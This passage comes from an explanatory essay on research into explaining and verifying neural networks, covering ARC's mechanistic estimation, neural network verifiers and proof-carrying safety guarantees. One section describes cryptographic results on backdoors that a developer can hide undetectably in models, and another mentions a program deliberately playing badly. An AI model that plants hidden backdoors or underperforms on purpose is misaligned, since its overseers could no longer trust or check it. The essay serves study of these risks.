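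The method's advantage is greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues compared it with sampling limited to about 5,700 runs. An event that occurs once in 570,000 inputs would probably not appear in 5,700 runs, so sampling would estimate its probability as zero. The mechanistic estimate had a typical error of less than 30 per cent. ARC cares about this case because a dangerous failure of an AI system might be too rare to appear in any test.

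ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* applies related methods to other random problems, such as counting the ways to satisfy a random logical formula.

ARC's methods break down as networks get deeper, so in 2026 it started a public contest to improve them, with at least $100,000 in prizes. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expects the best one to be mechanistic. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 units, and the second used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 units and had a closing date of 17 October.

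The published entries don't settle whether ARC is right. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports a squared error about 2.7 times lower than the sampling baseline's, and a score 4.2 times better once adjusted for computation. That entry runs a carefully chosen fixed set of inputs through every network, so it isn't mechanistic in ARC's sense. But *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey, mentions one contestant who found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions had beaten their own, and nearly all of those had no published description.

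### From random weights to trained ones

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the plan to a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so the random case is the base case. The inductive step would be a way to update the estimate after each step of training.

ARC doesn't have that step yet. In a random network, nearly all the higher-order relationships are small enough to ignore. Training can make a few of them very important, and the method would need information about which ones to track. ARC hopes to provide this information as advice, which a second algorithm would build up by following the training run.

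The estimates also need an exact description of the inputs, which doesn't exist for natural images or text, so even ARC can't avoid samples entirely. Winer proposes learning about the inputs from samples but analysing the network mechanistically. For example, if the inputs follow a bell curve with an unknown average, one could estimate that average from samples and then calculate the network's behaviour over the whole curve. He considers this safe because training might have shaped a network to look good to its developers, whereas nothing has shaped nature to do so. ARC has spent little time on this problem.

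A mechanistic estimate also needs an exactly defined score to predict. For AlgZoo, the score is how often the network finds the right position. The lack of a specification for recognising cats is also a problem here.

### Christiano's two bets

Christiano, who returned to ARC in 2026 as its executive director, says that its plan depends on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is "very likely" true. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he gives a "less than 50-50" chance. He thinks ARC has about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work unnecessary. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

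The argument that explanations exist draws on the history of mathematics and science. A search algorithm might succeed 99 per cent of the time when someone expected 1 per cent, or simulated billiard balls might collect on one side of the table. Christiano argues that people have eventually understood the cause of essentially every such surprise well enough to predict the result. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls a similar idea the no-coincidence principle.

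This is reasonable evidence, but the sample is biased, because researchers choose problems they hope to solve and a pattern nobody can explain may attract less attention. The examples are also far simpler than a language model. Christiano himself notes that if he gives GPT-5.6 random problems from a simple family, he can measure how many it solves but cannot deduce that number from the weights.

The case that explanations can be found with a practical amount of computation is weaker. Mathematicians have found and explained many patterns by hand, so the two tasks have been roughly equally difficult. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated patterns, and Christiano hopes that it could find their explanations too. ARC failed to explain the 432-weight network despite a lot of skilled work, even though a network that small is easy to train. This is only mild evidence against Christiano's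 hope, because people did that work mostly by hand, and he is hoping for an automatic search that nobody has built. Christiano says that ARC is prepared to give up on a method if the computation it needs grows faster than the computation needed for training.

An explanation of this kind might be as long as the network and no easier to read. Asked about a chess program, Christiano said the explanation should predict how often the program wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games would take. It would never contain a statement that the program was playing badly on purpose, but the predicted chance of winning would fall in any games where it did. That could be enough to detect a hidden fault, though not to teach anyone how the program plays chess.

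### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Cryptography provides the clearest reason to doubt that explanations are always practical to find. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that a dishonest developer can hide a backdoor in some kinds of trained model. The backdoor lets the developer change the model's answer by making a small, secret change to the input.

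The theorem has two main versions. The first covers inspectors who can run the model but can't see inside it, and assumes that digital signatures can be made practically impossible to forge. The second covers inspectors who can see all the weights and the training data, but it applies only to a few simple kinds of model that use random features. For these models, no efficient method can distinguish one with a backdoor from one without. For one of these kinds, the proof assumes that recovering a secret from many slightly wrong equations is hard, which most cryptographers believe.

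The developer's secret key completely explains the backdoor, so the theorem doesn't contradict the bet that every phenomenon has an explanation. But if the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient method can always find that explanation from the weights alone.

The theorem covers backdoors that a developer plants on purpose using a secret key. Gradient descent uses no such key, so the theorem doesn't show that ordinary training produces anything similar. However, nobody has proved that a large network can't develop equally hidden behaviour by itself. The theorem matters more directly to someone who gets a network from a developer they don't trust, because inspecting the weights may not reveal a backdoor.

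Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what it does. Winer describes the related problem that if someone scrambled a network this way, analysing its weights would be hopeless. ARC's answer is to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it appears. If the developer were dishonest, this would work only if the observers could also trust the source of the random numbers, because the developers in the second version of the theorem hide the backdoor there.

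### A weaker claim that explanations exist

In 2025, ARC published the computational no-coincidence conjecture, which is about whether explanations exist, not how to find them. It concerns reversible circuits, which transform strings of bits through a series of steps that can be undone.

A circuit that works on 30-bit strings has $2^{20}$ possible inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffles strings more or less at random, about 1 in 1,024 of these inputs, or about 1,024 in total, will give outputs that also end in ten zeros. The chance that none will is around $e^{-1024}$, or less than 1 in $10^{400}$, so a circuit with no such inputs has a property that is almost impossible to get by luck.

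The conjecture is that such a circuit always has a reason for this property that a computer can check. More exactly, there is a fast program that reads a circuit together with some advice and either accepts or rejects. For every circuit with the property, some advice of reasonable length makes the program accept, but for at least 99 per cent of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The advice doesn't have to be a proof, because the checker may wrongly accept up to 1 per cent of random circuits. There also doesn't have to be an efficient way to find the advice, so the conjecture could hold even in cases like the hidden backdoors. If a designer builds a circuit with the property and then scrambles it, the advice can be the original design and a record of the scrambling, which the checker can follow. That advice exists even if only the designer could find it.

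The conjecture remains unproved. In 2025, John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson proposed replacing its circuits with certain wide random neural networks. A version for neural networks would imply that whenever a trained network has a property that would be astonishing in a random one, there is a checkable reason for it. This would support Christiano's bet that explanations exist, but not his bet that finding them is practical.

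If the conjecture is false, some circuits have an extraordinary property for no reason that any fast program could check. Even then, ordinary training might not produce such networks, because each step of gradient descent has a known cause. A complete record of training therefore explains where the weights came from.

A mechanistic estimate has to be fast, so such a record isn't enough. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned only from games against itself. Like the script that trains a network on addition problems, a short program could reproduce AlphaZero's weights, but only by repeating the whole training run. Winer suggests that useful advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. He says ARC doesn't yet have a non-trivial example of learned structure that it fully understands in this way, and that continued failure to find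 one would be "a huge red flag".

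## What a proven guarantee about a model requires

A mechanistic estimate can be wrong about a particular network, whereas a guarantee has to hold for every input it covers, or fail no more often than it states. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, list three things that a guarantee about an AI system's effects needs:

1. A specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
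2. A world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
3. A verifier, which produces a proof, open to checking by others, that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

Suppose a network controls the current that charges a battery, and the specification is that the battery never gets hotter than 45°C. The network outputs a current, not a temperature, so a proof needs equations for how current heats the battery and a range for the temperature of the room. It can then show that the currents the network sets keep the battery at or below 45°C in every situation the equations allow. If the room gets hotter than that range, the guarantee no longer applies.

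The specification for a network that adds numbers concerns only its outputs, so a proof needs almost no model of the world. Most proofs about neural networks so far are of this simpler kind.

Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker guarantees, such as a proved upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification. They don't accept testing alone. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safety rules within a day of its release. Tests also assume that conditions stay the same. If a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but other drivers might later become more aggressive around such cars. (Even the first inference is generous. A car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of covering a million miles without failing.)

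### Proving a property of a small network

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units, whose output is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

ReLU, the usual non-linear function, keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The output is the distance between the two inputs. Suppose the specification requires the output never to exceed 1.5 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. The network meets this specification, since the largest possible distance is 1, but no number of test runs would prove it.

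The simplest method of proof, interval bound propagation, works out the lowest and highest value that each quantity could take:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$ | −1 | 1 |
| Each hidden unit | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 2 |

The upper bound of 2 is correct but too loose to prove the specification. It allows both hidden units to equal 1 at once, although one equals 1 only when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and the other only when $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls errors like this "stupid mistakes", but adds that methods prone to them work well in practice. Such errors can stop a correct verifier from proving a true specification, but they never cause it to prove a false one.

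Splitting the problem into two cases gives the exact maximum, which is 1. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the second unit is 0 and the first is at most 1. If $x_1 < x_2$, the first unit is 0 and the second is at most 1. The output is therefore at most 1 in both cases.

A better kind of bound can sometimes avoid the split. For any $z$ between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU lies on or below a straight line:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{z+1}{2}$$

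Writing $z$ for $x_1 - x_2$, the output is at most $\frac{z+1}{2} + \frac{-z+1}{2} = 1$. The two $z$ terms cancel because the lines, unlike intervals, record how each bound depends on the inputs. But the lines are also imprecise, since they allow an output of 1 when $x_1 = x_2$, where the network gives 0. In a deep network this imprecision can build up from layer to layer until the final bound is useless.

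The leading verifiers use a method called branch and bound. They calculate linear bounds on the network's output, split a case in two if its bounds are too loose, and repeat this for each new case. Many also search for a counterexample, an input that breaks the specification, because finding one proves that the specification doesn't hold and ends the search.

### Why verification can take so long

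A verifier may have to consider two cases for each hidden unit whose input could be positive or negative, so $n$ such units can produce $2^n$ cases. For 300 units that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Verifiers usually need far fewer, because many units have inputs that never change sign in the region of interest, and splitting on one unit often fixes the sign for several others.

*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, introduced an influential verifier that splits a unit only when it has to. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the algorithm temporarily lets a ReLU's input and output be inconsistent and repairs the inconsistencies as it goes.

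Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. Specifically, this applies to deciding whether any input to a ReLU network breaks a given property. The reason is that a small network can encode a logic puzzle. Take the formula "($a$ or $b$) and (not $a$ or $b$)", with 1 for true and 0 for false. A network can calculate

$$y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b) - \text{ReLU}(a - b)$$

The first ReLU equals 1 only if $a$ and $b$ are both false, which makes the first half of the formula false. The second equals 1 only if $a$ is true and $b$ is false, which makes the second half false. So $y$ is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false.

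The network needs a second output to rule out fractions. For each variable, this output adds $\text{ReLU}(a) - \text{ReLU}(2a - 1)$, which is zero if $a$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between (for $a = 0.3$ it is 0.3). The formula can then be true exactly when some input gives $y = 1$ and a second output of zero. Here, setting $b = 1$ makes it true. With 100 variables there are $2^{100}$ combinations, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every formula. A verifier that was fast for every network would provide such a method.

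This result concerns the worst case, and many actual cases are easier. The annual verification competition includes 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables, encoded as networks in a similar way. In 2026, four verifiers solved them all.

The difficulty of a proof depends on how the network does its calculation as well as on what it calculates. The same competition uses a program called ReluSplitter, which makes a property harder to prove by rewriting the network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its units can change sign. A developer who wants a provable network can therefore make the proof somewhat easier by changing how the network does its calculation.

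#### Rice's theorem

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem as a reason nobody can verify AI systems. The theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. The proof relies on programs that may run forever, since no general method can tell whether such programs will ever produce an answer.

A neural network of fixed size always finishes after a known number of steps. If its inputs are numbers of limited precision, there are finitely many possible inputs, and a computer could in principle test every one. The obstacle to proving a guarantee about such a network is therefore the amount of computation required.

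The theorem becomes relevant if a model can keep writing and reading an unlimited amount of text, since such a system could run any program. Even then, it only rules out a general method that works for all systems. It doesn't prevent a proof about a particular system, just as it doesn't prevent people from proving that the school method of addition is correct.

### What current verifiers can handle

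The competition gives each verifier a network, a property and a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. The table shows its results on five of the sets:

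| Networks | Weights | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifiers have become much faster on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise pilots how to turn. Katz and colleagues used these networks to test Reluplex. Early verifiers took from seconds to days on each property and never finished some. Three verifiers now settle all 186 problems, with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

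The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how much a verifier has proved about it. VGGNet-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but each of its 18 properties concerns small changes to one photograph. Some properties allow changes to a single pixel, and others to all 150,528 values in the image. Proving that the label stays the same under such changes doesn't show that the label was right, or that the network would handle a different photograph of the same object.

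The 77 unsolved cases make the verifiers look slightly worse than they are, because the set leaves out images that a basic verifier can already handle. But the vision transformers have only two or three layers and thousands of times fewer weights than a small language model. Their designers also simplified them to make verification easier, for example by replacing layer normalisation, which caused trouble for Huang and colleagues too when they extracted programs.

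Training can make a network easier to verify, at a cost in accuracy. Two networks trained in this way on CIFAR-10 gave these results:

| Largest change to each pixel, as a share of its full range | Labelled correctly | Proved to stay correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

An ordinary trained network labels about 96 per cent of these photographs correctly, so developers give up a lot of accuracy to get guarantees about changes that people would barely notice.

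#### Checking the verifiers

Verifiers are software, so they can contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded one wrong answer from α,β-CROWN in the main track, 94 from NeuralSAT and 955 from Agate. These totals include missing or invalid counterexamples, and Agate's developer blames a late bug for many of Agate's errors.

When a verifier claims that a property is false, the organisers can check the claim by running the network on the counterexample. They have no equally simple check for a claim that a property is true, so they mark it as wrong only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample.

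On the vision transformers, a verifier called ACT claimed to have proved all 200 properties, far more than the winner's 123. Any false claims would probably have gone unnoticed, because nobody found a counterexample to any of the properties, and the set's designers had already removed most images with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other sets, so its score of 100 per cent is weak evidence.

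The second-placed verifier, Vibecheck, gave no wrong answers in the main track. Claude Code wrote it over two months, and its makers call it "vibe-coded". Its record is an impressive test result, but it doesn't prove that the verifier is free of errors. The organisers eventually want to require every claim that a property holds to come with a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, most of the competition's results will lack such a proof, which is part of the third item on Dalrymple and colleagues' list.

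Rounding is another source of error. Verifiers often treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round the result of each operation. Ladner and colleagues note that whether an input very close to the boundary counts as a counterexample can depend on the software that runs the network. A complete guarantee therefore needs a model of the computer's arithmetic, even if the specification concerns only the network's outputs.

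### Shorter proofs through understanding

The competition's verifiers work from the weights and the architecture, without using knowledge of what the network has learned. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether knowing the algorithm a network has learned makes proofs about it shorter. ARC funded the project.

They trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92 per cent of the $64^4$ (about 17 million) possible lists. They wanted to prove a lower limit on this accuracy over all the lists, rather than prove results around one input at a time.

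The learned algorithm is simple. When the number at a position goes up by one, the attention to that position grows by a factor of about 3.4, so most of the attention usually goes to the largest number. The attention head then copies the number it attends to.

The team wrote 102 proof strategies, which use this explanation to different degrees. The table gives the average cost and result for four of them:

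| Strategy | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the transformer on every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern of attention | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Consider the list 50, 12, 30, 7. The team proved that if a transformer of this type is right on 50, 12, 12, 7 and on 50, 30, 30, 7, along with a few similar lists, it is also right on the original. Most of the 17 million lists therefore don't need a separate check. Going from four numbers to ten multiplies the number of possible lists by about 69 billion, but the computation required by the second strategy grows only with the square of the length.

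The third strategy saves more computation by treating many numbers together. Numbers well below the largest receive little attention, so the proof can assume the worst about all of them at once. The proof counts a list as wrong whenever it can't show that the transformer gets it right, so the proved accuracy falls to 70.2 per cent even though the transformers are no less accurate.

#### Why the guarantees get weaker

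The loss has the same cause as the loose bound of 2 for the small network. Suppose a score is the sum of $y$ and $-y$, where $y$ can be anything from 0 to 10. The score is always 0. But if a proof uses the lowest value of each term separately, those values are 0 and −10, so it shows only that the score is at least −10.

The refinement missing from the last row deals with this by moving whatever the two parts have in common into one of them before looking for the lowest values. It doubled the proved accuracy with almost no extra computation. It works because the team knew from studying the transformers which quantities hardly vary.

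Proofs were also stronger for transformers that matched the explanation more closely. The proved accuracy is therefore a useful test of how faithful an explanation is to the model, since a vague or wrong explanation can't support a strong proof.

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, the small part of each weight matrix that the explanation leaves out. The transformer multiplies several of these matrices, and the errors from leaving out the noise mostly cancel. But nobody could give a short reason why, so a proof had to assume that the errors all add up in the worst way. This made the bound on the error orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee worthless. The problem will probably be worse in networks with more layers. The team suggests replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of the typical case, which is ARC's approach.

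#### Later work on compact proofs

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used the method to settle a disagreement. They studied networks trained to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Earlier researchers had explained such networks in two different ways.

The team's verifier takes in the weights and an explanation, and builds an idealised network from the explanation. It then calculates the right answer's lead in the idealised network and how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 5 points and no score differs by more than 2, the right answer must still lead by at least 1 in the real network. A false explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false, because the verifier checks everything against the actual weights.

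Neither of the earlier explanations led to a useful guarantee. A proof based on a new explanation, which combined parts of both, guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. The proof was only three times faster than testing all 14,400 pairs, so its value lies in testing the explanation. The 55 per cent without a strong guarantee may work differently, or the proof may be too loose for them.

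Wu and colleagues also mention work by Chun Hei Yip and others on modular addition, the task that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Yip's team found a simple description of what the ReLU units contribute. This let them put an upper bound on the network's error in time that grows only linearly with the network's size.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how the method might extend to models whose internal vectors researchers have split into features, like those in attribution graphs. This is hard because several features can affect the same neuron. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 3 from one feature and −2 from another. It outputs 1, but a calculation using only the stronger feature gives 3, so a proof based on that calculation has to allow for an error of 2. Similar errors at thousands of neurons could make the guarantee useless. The paper gives a way to measure these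 interactions, which could help researchers find features that interfere less. It describes how to construct such a proof in principle, but this is still far from a guarantee about a working language model.

### Proving the extracted program instead

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes proving guarantees about ordinary code instead of about a neural network. A developer trains a network to find a good method, extracts that method as code, and proves that the code meets its specification. The developer then discards the network and runs the code. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI systems to do much of the extraction and proving.

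The binary adder that MIPS extracted, which its researchers proved correct, is a small example of the whole process.

An advantage of this plan is that the program doesn't have to be faithful to the network. If the program meets its specification, it doesn't matter whether the two disagree, because nobody will use the network. The plan also avoids Gross and colleagues' problem with noise, since the noise is in the network's weights and isn't carried over to the program.

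The plan still needs an exact specification and a program that does the job well, and image recognition has neither. A program extracted from a language model would lack whatever the extraction missed, which at present is almost everything.

A task with an exact specification may not need a network at all. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) says of formally defining correctness: "if we could, we probably would not need a neural network anymore." That goes too far, because factoring has a short specification but no known fast method. People may also want to prove one property of a network, such as never advising a turn towards another aircraft, without specifying everything it should do. Still, the point narrows the range of tasks for which training and extraction would be the best route to a proved program, because a developer can skip both steps if an AI system can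 write the program directly from the specification.

#### Verified code written by AI

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested how well language models do this. "Vericoding" means generating code from a formal specification along with a proof that the code meets it. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages:

| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
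|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus/Rust | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

The gap between Dafny and Lean probably reflects how much of the proof the model has to write. Dafny passes many steps to an automatic solver, while Lean usually needs more of the proof written out. The problem sets also differ, so the table isn't a controlled comparison of the languages.

On an older Dafny test, in which the model only has to supply the proof, the success rate rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher on the main benchmark too.

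A failed proof does little harm, because the proof checker rejects it and the model can try again. The user doesn't have to trust the model, because the checker is an ordinary program that works the same way no matter who wrote the proof. This is a big advantage over judging a model's code by reading it or running a few tests.

However, the checker can't detect a mistake in the specification, such as a definition of sorting that accepts an empty list as the output for any input. Bursuc and colleagues found that adding a description in ordinary language didn't significantly improve success rates. That makes sense if the score depends only on satisfying the formal specification, but then a high score doesn't show that the specifications captured what people wanted.

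### Guarantees about the outside world

For systems that can't become ordinary code, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest proving that individual actions are safe instead. An AI system that nobody understands could submit a proof with each action it proposes, and a simple checker would block any action without a valid proof. In the battery example, the checker would only have to confirm that, according to the equations, the proposed current keeps the temperature below 45°C, however large or opaque the network is.

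Each proof concerns one proposed action, which avoids the exponential computation needed to prove how a large network behaves on all inputs. The difficulty shifts to the world model and the specification, which now have to cover everything that might go wrong.

In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked, launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop this approach. Under the plan, AI systems would help experts write world models and specifications for particular uses, such as balancing an electricity grid. A "gatekeeper" would then let another AI system act only within limits proved safe.

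#### Can anyone specify harm?

Critics object that the effects people care about most don't have exact definitions. A maximum temperature is easy to specify, but "do not harm anyone" would require defining harm and what it means to cause it. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that neither is easy to formalise in general. They point to existing theoretical proposals and suggest defining harm separately for each use, or combining several specifications so that a mistake in one matters less.

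Defining harm separately for each use seems the most promising of these answers, because engineers already work with limits on temperature, voltage and distance. Combining specifications helps less if they all leave out the same thing.

The competition's sentence classifiers show how difficult this is even for a modest requirement. One of them is meant to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. The benchmark uses reworded versions of each question, and a language model turns every version into a list of 30 numbers. The specification is that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the smallest box that contains all these lists.

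These results fall somewhat short of the guarantee people want. The box probably contains lists of numbers that no sentence would produce, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be harmless. A new phrasing of the question could also fall outside the box, where the 418 proofs don't apply. The proofs also don't cover the language model that turns sentences into numbers, which is far larger than the 4,000-weight classifier.

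#### Is the world model right?

A flawless proof can still fail in practice if the world model it relies on is wrong. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argues that even a proof based on current physics could become irrelevant the next time physicists revise their theories. It also cites the view that mathematical guarantees are impossible for adaptive systems in unpredictable surroundings.

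Tegmark and Omohundro answer that physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems". This is nearly true of digital systems, since engineers design computers to follow exact rules. Physical models are less complete but often good enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade when built in the 1870s. Better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. That theory didn't depend on a final account of physics either, so Goertzel's point about revisions doesn't worry me much for ordinary machines.

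The claim about social systems is much harder to defend. Nobody has equations that reliably predict how voters, investors or drivers will react to something new. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars, which is a problem for world models as well as for tests. If the model left out this change, the proof would still be valid, but it would not apply to how people now drive.

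They answer that a world model can include a range of possibilities wide enough to contain the truth, or several models with different probabilities, rather than predict exactly what will happen. A proof might allow for other cars braking or swerving at any moment, as hard as their tyres permit, so that it doesn't have to assume anything about their drivers' state of mind.

This works well when physics limits what can go wrong, as it does with braking. But wider ranges make proofs harder and the permitted behaviour more cautious, and if the ranges are wide enough, a car can be proved safe only if it stays parked. Physics doesn't usefully limit how people might respond to an AI system that advises them or negotiates with them, so someone would have to judge what range to allow for. Writing that judgement down as a world model at least lets other people inspect and dispute it, which is harder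 when the assumptions are hidden in a set of tests.
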